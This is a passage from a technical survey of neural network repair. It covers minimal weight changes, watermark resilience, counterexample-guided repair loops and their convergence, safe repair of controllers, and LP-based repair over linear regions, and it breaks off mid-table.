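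Goldberger and colleagues thought the absolute values in the sum norm ruled out a linear program (LP), so they used a slower verifier, which couldn't handle more than five watermarks. Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that auxiliary variables make an LP possible. For each weight change w, the LP gets an extra variable t with −t ≤ w ≤ t, and it minimises the sum of the t's.

The most resilient watermark needed about 26 per cent more weight change to alter than the least resilient under the maximum norm, and 67 per cent more under the sum norm. The smallest change always gave the watermark the label that had previously scored second. A developer who wants a resilient watermark should therefore look for a large gap between the top two scores.

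With all 100 watermarks altered, the network classified 5 per cent of digits correctly, which is worse than guessing. Goldberger and colleagues concluded that 100 watermarks were enough to protect it. But in one of their runs under the sum norm, a change aimed at five watermarks altered 80 of the 100 without a significant loss of accuracy, which gives some reason to doubt that conclusion.

Fu and Li (2021) give a stronger reason in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*. They altered all 100 watermarks in the same network and kept its accuracy at 96.8 per cent. Instead of changing the existing weights, they added small patch networks, each of which affects the output only in and immediately around the linear region of one watermark. The 5 per cent loss therefore came from changing the output weights in this way, and adding neurons can avoid it.

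A guarantee of resilience should also cover changes to more than one layer. In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) built watermarks that provably survive any change to the network's parameters below a certain size. They measured size with the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes.

### Changing several layers

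Changing two layers may correct the inputs with a smaller total change than changing only one. In *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, Refaeli and Katz (2021) avoid multiplying unknown weight changes together by splitting the network at a hidden layer and proposing new values for that layer on each input to be corrected. One single-layer repair makes the first half produce these values, and another makes the second half turn them into the right output. The program then tries other values, keeping the smallest combined change it has found, until it reaches its time limit.

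Refaeli and Katz's example network has one input and three hidden layers of two neurons. For the input 1, the last hidden layer has the values 10 and 1, the first output is their sum, 11, and the second is −11. The repair must make the second output larger than the first by at least 0.1. The smallest single-layer repair under the sum norm changes an output weight from 1 to −1.21, a change of 2.21. With two layers, Refaeli and Katz first change an early weight from 0.01 to 0. The next weight is 1,000, so this reduces the hidden value of 10 to 0. Changing another output weight from −1 to 1.1 completes the repair, for a total change of 2.11.

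Refaeli and Katz warn that their method may miss the smallest change, and here it does. The hidden value of 1 also depends on a weight of 0.01. Setting that weight to 0 and changing the first output weight from 1 to −1.01 gives outputs of −10.1 and −10, with a total weight change of only 2.02. The program would have to cut the network at a different layer to find this repair.

In practice, changing a second layer helped little. Refaeli and Katz ran 2,000 repairs of a single input and 2,000 repairs of two inputs at once on a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 20 neurons each. They measured the size of the weight changes with the maximum norm.

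| Inputs repaired | Layers changed | Average size of change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one | 0.0307 | 93.9% |
| 1 | two | 0.0305 | 94.0% |
| 2 | one | 0.0464 | 91.6% |
| 2 | two | 0.0459 | 91.8% |

The single-layer method usually finished within a minute, while the two-layer search took longer and had a limit of 1,000 seconds. Refaeli and Katz tried three layers once, for an hour, and found a change of 0.25, larger than any of the 2,000 single-layer changes for one input. Allowing more layers can't increase the true minimum, because the extra layers can always stay as they are, so the large result reflects how hard the search is.

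### Whether small weight changes keep behaviour the same

In repair, the size of the weight change is a proxy for how much the network's behaviour changes on other inputs, whereas in the watermark experiments the size itself was what mattered.

If no weight in the output layer changes by more than δ, no output can move by more than δ times the sum of the hidden values. An input keeps its label if the gap between its two highest outputs is more than twice that amount. In the toy network, (4, 4) has hidden values 0 and 4 and a gap of 8. A change of 0.1 moves each output by at most 0.4, so the label is safe. A change of 1 can move each output by 4, which is just enough to close the gap, and the repair of the output layer did close it.

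A weight change guarantees similar behaviour if it is small compared with the gaps between outputs, after allowing for the size of the hidden values. The guarantee weakens as layers get wider, because many small changes add up. It weakens further for early layers, because later weights can amplify a change, as the weight of 1,000 did in Refaeli and Katz's example. The size of a change is therefore hard to judge without knowing the network. Goldberger and colleagues corrected known counterexamples in an ACAS Xu network with changes of about 0.003, a hundredth of the change a watermark needed.

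Refaeli and Katz's comparison of search methods provides some of the best evidence that smaller weight changes preserve more accuracy. On the same 100 single-input repairs, a random search found changes of 0.152 on average and left the network with 69 per cent accuracy. A greedy search, which repeatedly moves to the nearby option that requires the smallest change, found changes of 0.013 and left it with 94 per cent. But minimal repairs can still greatly reduce accuracy. The worst single-layer repairs left the network with 58.5 per cent accuracy after correcting one input and 31 per cent after correcting two.

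Fu and Li call weight change "a poor proxy" for change in the network's function. They instead minimise the largest change in the output, and their patches can keep that change local. However, *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) compared such patches with changes to existing weights in robot controllers and found that the patches significantly reduced performance inside the repaired regions.

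Majd, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization*, also argue that a minimal weight change doesn't guarantee good performance. They minimise the network's original training error together with the size of the change, while requiring the property to hold on sampled inputs. In their tests on a rotation task and a robot arm, however, size was a reasonable guide to performance, since repairing the output layer took the largest weight changes and gave the largest errors.

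*Causality-based Neural Network Repair* (2022) proposes to minimise the probability that the original and repaired networks give different labels. This goal is closer to what most users want, but it requires knowing which inputs to expect. In practice, the method uses the difference in accuracy, which misses some changes. For example, accuracy stays the same if a repair breaks as many inputs as it fixes.

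One argument for minimising the weight change is that these alternatives need data. Refaeli and Katz note that the original training set may be private or otherwise unavailable, whereas anyone with the weights can measure a weight change. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) still minimises the sum of the weight changes, subject to constraints that guarantee fairness.

But even a modest amount of data is worth using. In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) repaired DistilBERT, a small language model, on 108 altered sentences whose sentiment it had misclassified. Their method looks for a small change to one layer and can require that a list of protected inputs keep their labels. The table shows how the length of this list affected accuracy on 2,000 other reviews that the model had classified correctly before the repair, and on 1,207 new altered sentences.

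| Protected inputs | Accuracy on ordinary reviews | Accuracy on new altered sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 79.5% |
| 50 | 52.9% | 76.9% |
| 200 | 79.8% | 72.0% |
| 800 | 91.4% | 69.0% |
| 2,400 | 95.8% | 64.3% |

The task has only two labels, so an accuracy of 0.8 per cent means the repair swapped the labels of almost all ordinary reviews. Swapping labels corrects every misjudged sentence and evidently takes only a small weight change. Protecting more inputs prevents the swap, but the repair then generalises somewhat less well to new altered sentences.

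The number of weights changed may matter as much as the size of the changes. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), a language model edited the weights of small networks with planted faults. It removed all 16 faults it had detected, changing a median of three parameters. Fourteen of the repairs broke no correct decisions in a test of about 420,000 requests, and the other two broke 2 and 18. Some edits used very large weights, up to 50,000 in one case, which reduced reliability. Ordinary fine-tuning also repaired every network, in 0.6 seconds per run.

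## Repeating repair and verification until the property holds

A point repair covers only the listed inputs, so the property may still fail elsewhere in the region. Counterexample-guided repair therefore alternates between repair and verification.

### The loop

The version from Goldberger and colleagues has four steps:

1. Start a list with a known counterexample, and leave the network unchanged for now.
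2. Verify the current network. If the property holds, return the network and stop.
3. Otherwise, add the verifier's counterexample to the list.
4. Go back to the original weights, find the smallest change that corrects every input on the list, and return to step 2.

For example, suppose a model has one adjustable number b and computes y = b − x for inputs x from 0 to 1. The required property is y ≥ 0, and b starts at 0, so every input above 0 violates the property. If the verifier returns x = 1, the smallest correction is to raise b to 1. The next verification succeeds, and the loop ends after one correction.

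Step 4 uses the whole list because correcting only the newest counterexample can bring back an older one. It starts from the original weights because that makes the final change minimal. Any network that satisfies the property on the whole region also handles the listed inputs correctly, so the smallest change that corrects the list can't be larger than the smallest change that repairs the region. When the loop stops, the two are equal in size. Until then, the size of the latest change is a lower bound on the size of any full repair of the same layer.

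So if the loop stops and the verifier is sound, the property holds and no smaller change to that layer would have been enough. But the four steps don't guarantee that the loop stops, because a region contains infinitely many inputs and the verifier could find a new counterexample after every correction.

Goldberger and colleagues tried the loop on an ACAS Xu network that violated a property requiring a weak turn or no turn under certain conditions. They changed only the output layer and measured changes with the sum norm. The first two corrections changed one weight each, and the third changed two. They stopped the run after several days, while the verifier was still checking the third modified network. The counterexamples were fairly far apart, which suggested to them that the violation was not minor. The modified network handled some of the original violations correctly, but they had not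 proved that it satisfied the property.

Three corrections are too few to tell whether the loop would have converged. The immediate obstacle was the slow verifier. Today's leading verifiers are far faster on ACAS Xu networks, so the same experiment would probably complete many more rounds.

### Retraining with a penalty

Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, replaced the exact correction with further training. Their tool gives each output a satisfaction score, which is negative exactly when the output violates the property. For the second ACAS Xu property, which forbids "clear of conflict" from having the highest output, the score is the highest of the other outputs minus the "clear of conflict" output. An optimiser looks for counterexamples by minimising this score over the region. The tool then trains the network to minimise

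ordinary training loss + μ₁ · max(0, −s₁) + μ₂ · max(0, −s₂) + …

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the scores of the counterexamples, and each μ is a penalty weight. A corrected counterexample adds nothing to the total, and the ordinary loss keeps the network accurate on its original task. If the training data is unavailable, SpecRepair can train on random inputs labelled by the original network.

The penalty weights must be large enough for training to remove the counterexamples. In the model y = b − x, suppose that the ordinary loss is |b| and the only counterexample is x = 1. Training then minimises |b| + μ · max(0, 1 − b), where μ is the penalty weight. With μ = 0.5, the total loss is 0.5 at b = 0 and 1 at b = 1, so training leaves b at 0 and the counterexample remains. With μ = 2, the loss at b = 0 rises to 2 while the loss at b = 1 is still 1, so training moves b to 1 and removes the counterexample.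 SpecRepair updates the penalty weights during training.

SpecRepair runs a verifier only when the optimiser finds no more counterexamples, and typically only once. If the verifier finds one that the optimiser missed, training resumes. The tool has a fixed limit on the number of rounds, so it always stops, though possibly without a repair.

In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) later applied SpecRepair's correction step to the 34 ACAS Xu networks that violate the second property. They removed the limit on rounds and allowed three hours per network. With a verifier that stops at the first counterexample, they repaired all 34, a better success rate than any method achieved in the original SpecRepair tests. They attributed the improvement to better interaction with the verifier. They also compared each repaired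 network with its original on more than 24 million inputs, leaving out those where the original violated the property. The median agreement was 99.5 per cent.

### When the loop has to stop

Boetius and colleagues also asked whether the loop must eventually stop. They treat repair as robust optimisation, which minimises a cost under a constraint that must hold for every value of some uncertain quantity:

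minimise J(θ) subject to s(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every x in the region

Here θ stands for the weights and s for the satisfaction score. The cost J can be the training loss or the size of the weight change. There is one constraint for each of the region's infinitely many inputs. Each correction solves an easier problem that includes only the listed inputs, and each verification looks for the constraint that the current weights violate most. The answer depends on the model, the region and the verifier:

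| Model | Region | Verifier returns | Does the loop always stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression and other linear models | convex polytope | worst violation | yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron | box | worst violation | yes |
| Neural network | bounded | worst violation | unknown |
| Neural network | unbounded | worst violation | no |
| Any of these | any | any violation | no |

For linear models, the loop always ends. A linear function on a polytope takes its lowest value at a corner, so the worst violation is always at one of finitely many points, and the verifier must eventually return a corner that is already on the list. The last correction made the property hold there, and no other input has a lower score, so the property holds everywhere. A box with five inputs has 32 corners, which limits the loop to 32 corrections. The output of a single neuron only rises or only falls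 along each input, so the same argument works if the verifier chooses a corner whenever several inputs tie for the worst.

For linear models, this makes the loop unnecessary. Boetius and colleagues put the constraints for all corners into a single quadratic program, which minimises a quadratic cost under linear constraints. They tested it on regression models that predict where a database stores a key. With an allowed error of 100 positions, 72 per cent of the models satisfied their properties after repair, compared with 58 per cent for SpecRepair and 30 per cent for Ouroboros, another method that uses a loop. The quadratic program finds a repair whenever one exists, so no repair existed for the remaining 28 per cent. The two loops were limited to two and five rounds, which may have reduced their success rates.

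On an unbounded region, the loop can run forever. Consider a network with one adjustable weight θ and two outputs:

y₁ = max(0, −θ)
y₂ = max(0, θ − x)

The property is y₁ + y₂ ≥ 1 for every real x, and the objective to minimise is y₁. The best repair is θ = −1, which makes y₁ equal to 1 for every input. But the objective is zero for any positive θ, so the loop may start at θ = 1. The verifier returns an input above θ, say x = 2, where both outputs are zero. The correction θ = 3 fixes this input and keeps the objective at zero. The verifier then returns 4, the correction moves θ to 5, and θ keeps moving further from −1. If x couldn't exceed 10, the loop would end once θ reached 11.

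Boetius and colleagues base their main proof on a similar network with two weights, where some runs stop and others don't. For an ordinary fully connected network, they prove that the loop can run forever only when a single parameter may change.

Most properties used in practice have bounded input regions. The second ACAS Xu property sets no upper limit on the intruder's distance, but its region is still bounded because the networks accept only a limited range of inputs. Counterexamples in a bounded region can't diverge to infinity, so the earlier construction doesn't apply. The corner argument doesn't either, because a network's worst violation can lie anywhere in the region and can move whenever the weights change.

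If the verifier may return any violation, the loop can run forever, even on y = b − x. Suppose it returns 1/6, then 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, always slightly above the current b. Each correction raises b to the latest counterexample, so b approaches 1/2 and never reaches 1.

A safety margin prevents this creep. If every correction must make y at least 0.0001 on the listed inputs, b rises by more than 0.0001 each time, and the loop ends within 10,000 corrections. The final change may be slightly larger than the minimum. Boetius and colleagues used a margin of this size in their SpecRepair runs.

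The same reasoning extends to neural networks whose weights must stay within fixed limits, because the score can then change by at most some constant L per unit of distance between inputs. If every listed input has a score of at least m, a new counterexample must be more than m/L away from all of them, and a bounded region has room for only finitely many such counterexamples. With an exact correction step, the loop must either succeed or reach a list that no permitted weights can correct. But the number of rounds can be enormous. If m/L is a hundredth of the region's width, a box with five input dimensions has room for about ten billion counterexamples.

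### The worst violation or the first one found

The theory favours verifiers that return the worst violation, but most tools stop at the first one they find. Boetius and colleagues modified the ERAN verifier to do either, and compared how often each version led to a successful repair.

| Networks | Repair cases | Worst violation | First found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, second property | 34 | 82% | 100% |
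| Digit classifier, small changes to 25 images | 50 | 96% | 100% |
| Database index | 50 | 92% | 92% |
| Particle collision prediction | 100 | 90% | 90% |

On the two larger kinds of network, ACAS Xu and the digit classifier, using the worst violation usually took fewer rounds but more time overall, because each search was slower. Six of the ACAS Xu repairs ran out of time. Across all the experiments, failures came from timeouts or from training that couldn't correct the listed inputs, and none looked like an endless loop. So there is little reason to search for the worst violation in networks of this size.

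A falsifier, which searches for counterexamples but can't prove that none exist, can save more time. On the digit classifier, a gradient-based falsifier found counterexamples about ten times as fast as the verifier. Using it first gave the fastest repair in 70 per cent of cases, while the verifier alone was fastest in 26 per cent. The same falsifier generally found no counterexamples on the ACAS Xu networks. SpecRepair's optimiser was about ten times as fast as the verifier there, but the overall time saving was smaller because some repairs needed more rounds and some of the final proofs took longer.

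### Searching for the weights directly

The loop alternates between choosing weights for a few inputs and choosing an input for fixed weights. In *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, Cohen and Stricman (2022) combine these steps in a single query for weights that give every input in the region an acceptable output. They pass this query to Z3, a general-purpose solver for logical formulas about numbers. Only one or two weights can change. To keep the repaired network similar to the original, the query also requires it to label a minimum number of training examples correctly.

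A negative answer proves that no values of the chosen weights can repair the network. For one property of a network with 22 parameters, Cohen and Stricman tried all 231 pairs of weights. With the weakest similarity requirement, 156 pairs could repair the network, 61 provably couldn't, and the other 14 timed out after ten minutes.

They compared the method with a simple loop that verifies the network and, if the property fails, retrains it with 200 new examples from the region and 200 from the original data. The table gives the accuracy of the repaired networks. The direct search could change up to two weights, and its figures are the best of many attempts.

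| Network | Property | Direct search | Retraining loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 parameters | first | 99.3% | 97.3% |
| 22 parameters | second | 99.3% | 96.4% |
| 22 parameters | both | 97.4% | 94.6% |
| 162 parameters | first | 99.5% | 97.4% |
| 162 parameters | second | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 162 parameters | both | 99.6% | 96.1% |

The loop took a few tens of seconds at most, while the direct search over pairs took about 92,000 seconds of solver time, or more than 25 hours, for the first property of the smaller network. Cohen and Stricman ran the loop only once per case and acknowledge that better settings might improve it. The direct search's advantage of two or three points on such tiny networks hardly justifies the extra solver time.

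The difficulty comes from multiplying unknown weights by unknown inputs. Z3's method for such formulas can take time that is doubly exponential in the number of variables. Cohen and Stricman describe the problem as complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, meaning it is among the hardest problems in that level, which is one above NP. Wurm proves that repair belongs to this level when the changed weights come from a finite grid, but only conjectures that it is complete. With continuous weights, Wurm places repair in a different class, defined by formulas over the real numbers. Many tools search over continuous weights and then round the result, so a careful user would also verify the rounded network.

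### Controllers that act over time

A controller chooses a sequence of actions, each of which affects the situations it faces later. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) applies the repair loop to controllers, using starting states as the counterexamples. As before, the repaired controller is safe if the loop ends with a verifier confirming the property, but the loop may not end.

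It is also harder to know what to correct, because the mistake may come many steps before the accident. Suppose a car is 6 metres from an obstacle and moves 3 metres per step. In each step, the controller can either keep the speed or reduce it by 1 metre per step before the car moves. If it keeps the speed twice, the car hits the obstacle. If it brakes only in the second step, the car is 1 metre away at a speed of 2 and can no longer stop in time. If it brakes from the first step, the car moves to 4 metres, then to 3, and stops there. The repair therefore has to change the action at 6 metres, even though keeping the speed there doesn't cause a collision in that step.

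*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReachECO, a method that automates this reasoning. It works on controllers that divide the possible states into finitely many cells and take one action throughout each cell. Starting from a set of initial states, ReachECO computes boxes that contain every state the system could reach after each step. If a box can lead to an unsafe state, ReachECO searches for another action that keeps the system safe. If it finds none, it goes back one step and searches for a safe sequence of actions one step longer.

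A successful search gives a constraint, which lists the actions that keep the system safe in each cell along the way. A solver chooses one action per cell to satisfy all the constraints, preferring choices close to the original controller. If two constraints require different actions in the same cell, ReachECO goes back further and searches again. After each repair, it resumes verification from the earliest step that the change could affect.

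Kresse and colleagues prove that ReachECO always stops, because there are finitely many cells, actions and time steps. If it returns a controller, that controller is safe up to the chosen time limit, or forever if the set of reachable states has stopped growing. The method is complete only in a relative sense, meaning that it finds a repair if one exists among the actions it tries, its boxes are tight enough to prove that repair safe, and the solver doesn't time out. A repair may therefore still exist when ReachECO returns "unknown".

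The cost depends heavily on what ReachECO knows about losing states, from which no action can prevent an eventual accident. On a cruise control task, Kresse and colleagues measured the average time for repair and verification over five controllers:

| Information about losing states | Time |
|---|---|
| none | 163 s |
| learned during the repair | 29 s |
| partly computed in advance | 11 s |
| learned during the repair, trying only full braking | 5 s |
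| known exactly | 3 s |

With a larger set of initial states and exact knowledge of the losing states, ReachECO took 2 seconds and changed the action in 8 per cent of cells. A loop that retrained the same kind of controller on its failures took 25 seconds and changed the action in 97 per cent. A similar loop for ordinary ReLU controllers took 1,760 seconds.

In another test, a simulated car had to steer around two obstacles. The original controller was safe in all 1,000 sampled runs, but verification found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and verification then succeeded. The sampled runs almost never visited some of these cells. The danger in those cells may be real but rare, or it may exist only because the boxes include states the car can't reach. Kresse and colleagues tested only systems with few state variables and regard larger ones as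 the main remaining challenge.

Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, consider controllers that were provably safe until a new obstacle appeared. The original proof is a barrier certificate, a function B of the system's state that is at most zero on every initial state and positive on every unsafe one. B also satisfies B(next state) ≤ λB(current state) for some λ between 0 and 1, so it stays at or below zero once it starts there, and the system never becomes unsafe. A new obstacle can break this proof, so Lv and colleagues draw a box around it and repair the certificate only inside the box.

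Some methods avoid the counterexample loop by using a grid and a safety margin. Suppose a constraint requires some quantity to be at most zero, and that quantity changes by at most 5 per unit of distance. If every state lies within 0.01 of a grid point, requiring a value of −0.05 or less at each grid point guarantees that the constraint holds everywhere. This replaces infinitely many constraints with a finite list, but the list grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

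The repair first solves an LP for the last layer of the certificate, leaving the controller unchanged. The LP minimises the total violation of the constraints, and a total of zero means the local certificate is valid. If the total stays above zero, the method adjusts the controller as well, and as a last resort it retrains both inside the box. A final check tests whether the old and new certificates fit together where the system enters and leaves the box. If they do, the system is safe from both old and new obstacles for all time.

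| System | First obstacle | Third obstacle | Full retraining, first obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark B1 | 68 s | 14 s | 1,516 s |
| Benchmark B2 | 50 s | 11 s | 1,310 s |
| Mountain car | 322 s | 29 s | 1,114 s |
| Pendulum | 932 s | 86 s | failed within 2 hours |

Later obstacles take less computation because the method can adapt a certificate it has already repaired. Lv and colleagues report an average speed-up of 17.3 times over full retraining, but this covers only the three cases where retraining succeeded, and individual speed-ups range from about 3.5 to 26 times. After five obstacles, the controllers earned 16.2 per cent less reward on average than the original. Changing the size of the box also affected repair on the mountain car and the pendulum, where it failed at 60 per cent of the default size and required local retraining at 140 per cent.

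### Signs that a loop is not converging

It helps to record each round's counterexample, how much it violates the property, how much the weights changed and how long each step took. If verification takes most of the time, as it did for Goldberger and colleagues, the loop may be sound but the verifier may be too slow. In that case, a falsifier can find the early counterexamples and a faster verifier can handle the rest.

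When new counterexamples lie close to old ones and the violations are small, the loop may be making only slight progress each round, as in the b − x example. The easiest remedy is a larger margin, but a verifier that returns the worst violation can also help. Counterexamples that are far apart suggest that the property fails in several places. Adding several of them per round may help, but a region repair or full retraining may be more suitable, so it is worth measuring the violation rate before continuing.

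The correction step can also fail. If an exact solver can't correct every input on the list, no values of the chosen weights will work. The options are then to free more weights or to check the properties for conflicts. In Cohen and Stricman's smaller network, freeing a second weight raised the best accuracy for the first property from 86.9 to 99.3 per cent. If training fails to correct every input on the list, the penalty weights may be too small.

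Splitting the region is another option. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes a small network for which no single patch worked across a whole region. Cutting the region in half gave two properties with more accurate bounds, and the repair then succeeded.

With minimal corrections, the process can also stop once the weight change is larger than the user will accept. The size of the change can't shrink as the list grows, so at that point no acceptable repair of that layer exists.

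## Repair by linear programming over linear regions

The repair loop corrects one counterexample at a time and may need many rounds. Correcting the network's outputs at the corners of each linear region would correct them for all the inputs between those corners at once, but changing the weights can move the corners.

### Why one weight has two effects

Sotoudeh and Thakur explain the obstacle with a network that has one input and one output. For x between 0 and 2, it computes

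h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, x − 1)
y = h₂ − h₁

A third hidden neuron is active only for negative inputs, so we can ignore it here. The output is −x from 0 to 1 and stays at −1 from 1 to 2, because h₂ switches on at x = 1.

The weight on x in h₂ controls both the linear function on a region and where that region begins. Doubling the weight changes h₂ to max(0, 2x − 1). For x from 1 to 2, the output changes from −1 to x − 1. But h₂ now switches on at 0.5 instead of 1, so the outputs between 0.5 and 1 change as well.

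This makes it hard to solve for the weight. If the weight is w, the output at x = 0.75 is −0.75 + max(0, 0.75w − 1), which stays flat until w reaches 4/3 and then rises. An LP can't in general represent this bend, so a solver has to treat the two sides as separate cases. With many neurons and inputs, the number of combinations grows very quickly. Goldberger and colleagues use a verifier to search them.

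### Separating activations from values

Sotoudeh and Thakur solve this problem by giving each of the two effects its own set of weights. Their decoupled network contains two copies of the original, called channels. The activation channel runs the input through the original weights and records which neurons are active. The value channel then computes the output. Each neuron in the value channel passes on its sum unchanged, even if the sum is negative, when the corresponding neuron in the activation channel is active. Otherwise, it passes on zero.

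Both channels start with the same weights, so at first the decoupled network computes exactly what the original did. A repair changes only the value channel, so every linear region stays where it was. If the weight in h₂ doubles in the value channel alone, the output at x = 0.75 is still −0.75, because the copy of h₂ in the activation channel is still inactive there.

For a fixed input, the output is now linear in the weights of any one value layer. The layers before it haven't changed, so they deliver the same numbers as before. The repaired layer multiplies these numbers by its weights and adds up the results. In the later layers, the activation channel has already settled which neurons pass on their sums, and all the weights are constants. The new output is therefore

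N′(x) = N(x) + J·Δ

where Δ lists the weight changes and J contains the derivative of each output with respect to each weight. In an ordinary ReLU network, this formula holds only until some neuron switches. In a decoupled network, it holds for changes of any size. Changing two value layers together would multiply unknowns by each other again, so the method repairs one layer at a time.

Any linear requirement on the outputs is now a linear requirement on Δ. An LP solver finds the smallest Δ that meets the requirements, under the maximum norm or the sum norm, or proves that no such Δ exists.

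Point repair also works for smooth activation functions such as tanh. The value neuron then uses the tangent to the activation function at its twin's sum. If that sum is −1, tanh is about −0.76 and its slope is about 0.42, so the value neuron computes −0.76 + 0.42(z + 1), where z is its own sum. Region repair needs a piecewise linear network, because other networks have no linear regions whose corners it could correct.

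### Repairing two inputs

The example network gives N(0.5) = −0.5 and N(1.5) = −1. Sotoudeh and Thakur require the first output to lie between −1 and −0.8, and the second between −0.2 and 0. Let a be the change to the weight in h₁, and let b and c be the changes to the weight and the constant in h₂. Then

N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5a
N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c

The requirement at 0.5 means that a must be between 0.6 and 1. Choosing a = 0.6 lowers the output at 1.5 to −1.9, so 1.5b + c must be at least 1.7 to raise it to −0.2. Each unit of b adds 1.5 and each unit of c adds 1, so the smallest change is b = 1.133 and c = 0. The total change is 0.6 + 1.133, about 1.73, and the outputs are −0.8 and −0.2, both at the edge of what the requirement allows.

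The repaired network's output is −1.6x up to x = 1 and 0.533x − 1 beyond it, so it jumps from −1.6 to −0.47 at x = 1, between the two inputs. An ordinary ReLU network cannot do this, because its output is continuous. Fu and Li count this discontinuity as one of the method's main faults. Copying the new weights into an ordinary network would remove the jump but break the repair, because the neuron h₂ would switch on at x = 0.47 and raise the output at x = 0.5 to −0.73, outside the permitted range.

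In return, a decoupled network can be repaired with smaller changes. In the toy network with two inputs, the first layer had to change by 0.72 under the maximum norm to give (3, 4) label 1 by a margin of 0.1, because h₁ had to switch on. A decoupled version needs a change of only 0.293. Its second hidden neuron passes on −0.05, so the outputs are 0.05 and −0.05. The input (4, 4), which some of the ordinary repairs mislabelled, keeps label 2.

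### Repairing a whole interval

Now suppose that y must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The original network violates this property everywhere above x = 0.8. The interval covers parts of two linear regions, 0.5 to 1 and 1 to 1.5, and the output is a straight line on each part. A straight line stays between two limits if its ends do, so four constraints are enough, one for each end of each part. Sotoudeh and Thakur call these endpoints key points.

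| Key point | Output after the changes | Output with a = −0.2, b = c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 − 0.5a | −0.4 |
| 1, approached from the left | −1 − a | −0.8 |
| 1, approached from the right | −1 − a + b + c | −0.8 |
| 1.5 | −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c | −0.7 |

The input 1 appears twice because a repaired network's output may jump there, so the LP has to constrain the output on both sides. The property requires a to be at least −0.2 at 0.5 and at most −0.2 on the left of 1. So a must be −0.2, and with this value no other weight has to change. This single change corrects infinitely many inputs. Since h₂ is unchanged, the repair causes no jump and would also work in an ordinary network.

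When the LP has no solution, the ordinary network may still have a repair in the same layer. If the upper limit were −0.45 instead of −0.4, the constraint at 0.5 would require a to be at least −0.1, and the LP would have no solution, so no change to the first value layer would be enough. But changing the constant in h₂ from −1 to −0.5 in the ordinary network would make h₂ switch on at x = 0.5 and hold the output at −0.5 over the whole interval. The decoupled method can't find this repair because it never moves a boundary.

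For larger networks, the procedure still computes the linear regions inside the target region, lists the corners of each, and solves one LP for all of them. Computing the linear regions is the bottleneck, since their number can grow quickly with the dimension. Sotoudeh and Thakur could compute them for lines in the input space of large networks and for two-dimensional slices of the input space of medium-sized ones.

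### Three experiments against fine-tuning

SqueezeNet is an image classifier with 18 layers and 727,626 parameters. Sotoudeh and Thakur reduced it to nine classes, and it classified 93.6 per cent of ordinary images from those classes correctly. They then repaired it on 752 photographs from a collection that modern classifiers commonly get wrong. Before the repair, it labelled only 18.6 per cent of these correctly. They repaired each of ten layers separately and compared the results with two runs that fine-tuned the whole network with different batch sizes. The table shows the drawdown in percentage points, measured on about 500 ordinary images.

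| Photographs to correct | LP, best layer | LP, worst layer | Fine-tuning, batches of 2 | Fine-tuning, batches of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 39.0 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| 200 | 1.1 | 40.8 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 400 | 5.1 | 51.4 | 13.8 | 11.1 |
| 752 | 5.3 | 58.8 | 15.4 | 13.4 |

Both methods corrected the network's classification of every photograph. For all 752, the best LP repair took 8 minutes 28 seconds, while fine-tuning took 1 hour 22 minutes with small batches and 2 hours 33 minutes with large ones. Fine-tuning only one layer and stopping early did not reduce accuracy on ordinary images, but the network still misclassified at least 72 per cent of the photographs.

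The 8 minutes cover only the best layer, which a user can't identify without trying the others. Repairing all ten layers one after another took 4 hours 10 minutes. The layer that was quickest to repair lost 58.8 points, so the choice of layer matters a lot. Later layers did consistently better on this network, so they are a sensible place to start. Sotoudeh and Thakur also chose the best layer by its drawdown on the same images they used to report the result, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is. With 752 photographs, seven layers had a repair, two provably had none, and the solver ran out of time on one.

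In the second experiment, on the foggy digits, the 100 lines from clean to foggy images produced 16,024 key points. Finding the linear regions took one second, and the LP solver took 95 per cent of the total time for the second layer.

With 100 lines, well-tuned fine-tuning generalised better than the LP. With ten lines, the LP on the second layer did better, gaining 30.7 points on new foggy images and losing 1.3 on clean ones, while fine-tuning with the same settings as before gained 27.5 and lost 8.3. With 25 lines, fine-tuning gained more on foggy images, 51.0 points to the LP's 35.5, but still lost more on clean ones. The provable method therefore compares best with fine-tuning when there are few examples to learn from.

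The third experiment used an ACAS Xu network and a property that allows either of two advisories. The method could not handle the property's full five-dimensional region, so Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired ten randomly chosen two-dimensional slices that contained violations. An LP also cannot express a choice between advisories, because all its constraints must hold at once. At each key point, they therefore required whichever of the two advisories the original network ranked higher. This is stricter than the original property, so it can rule out good repairs.

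The guarantee extends to the inputs between corners only if the repair requires the same advisory at every corner of a linear region. Suppose the highest score wins, and the two permitted advisories score 10 and 0 at one corner and 0 and 10 at another, while a forbidden advisory scores 9 at both. The network is correct at both corners, but halfway between them the scores are 5, 5 and 9, so the forbidden advisory wins.

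The repair involved more than 150,000 key points and took 21 seconds. The linear program had a solution only for the last layer. Sotoudeh and Thakur measured the side effects on 5,466 violations outside the repaired slices and 5,466 inputs that the network had handled correctly.

| | LP | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Violations still wrong, of 5,466 | 290 | 216 |
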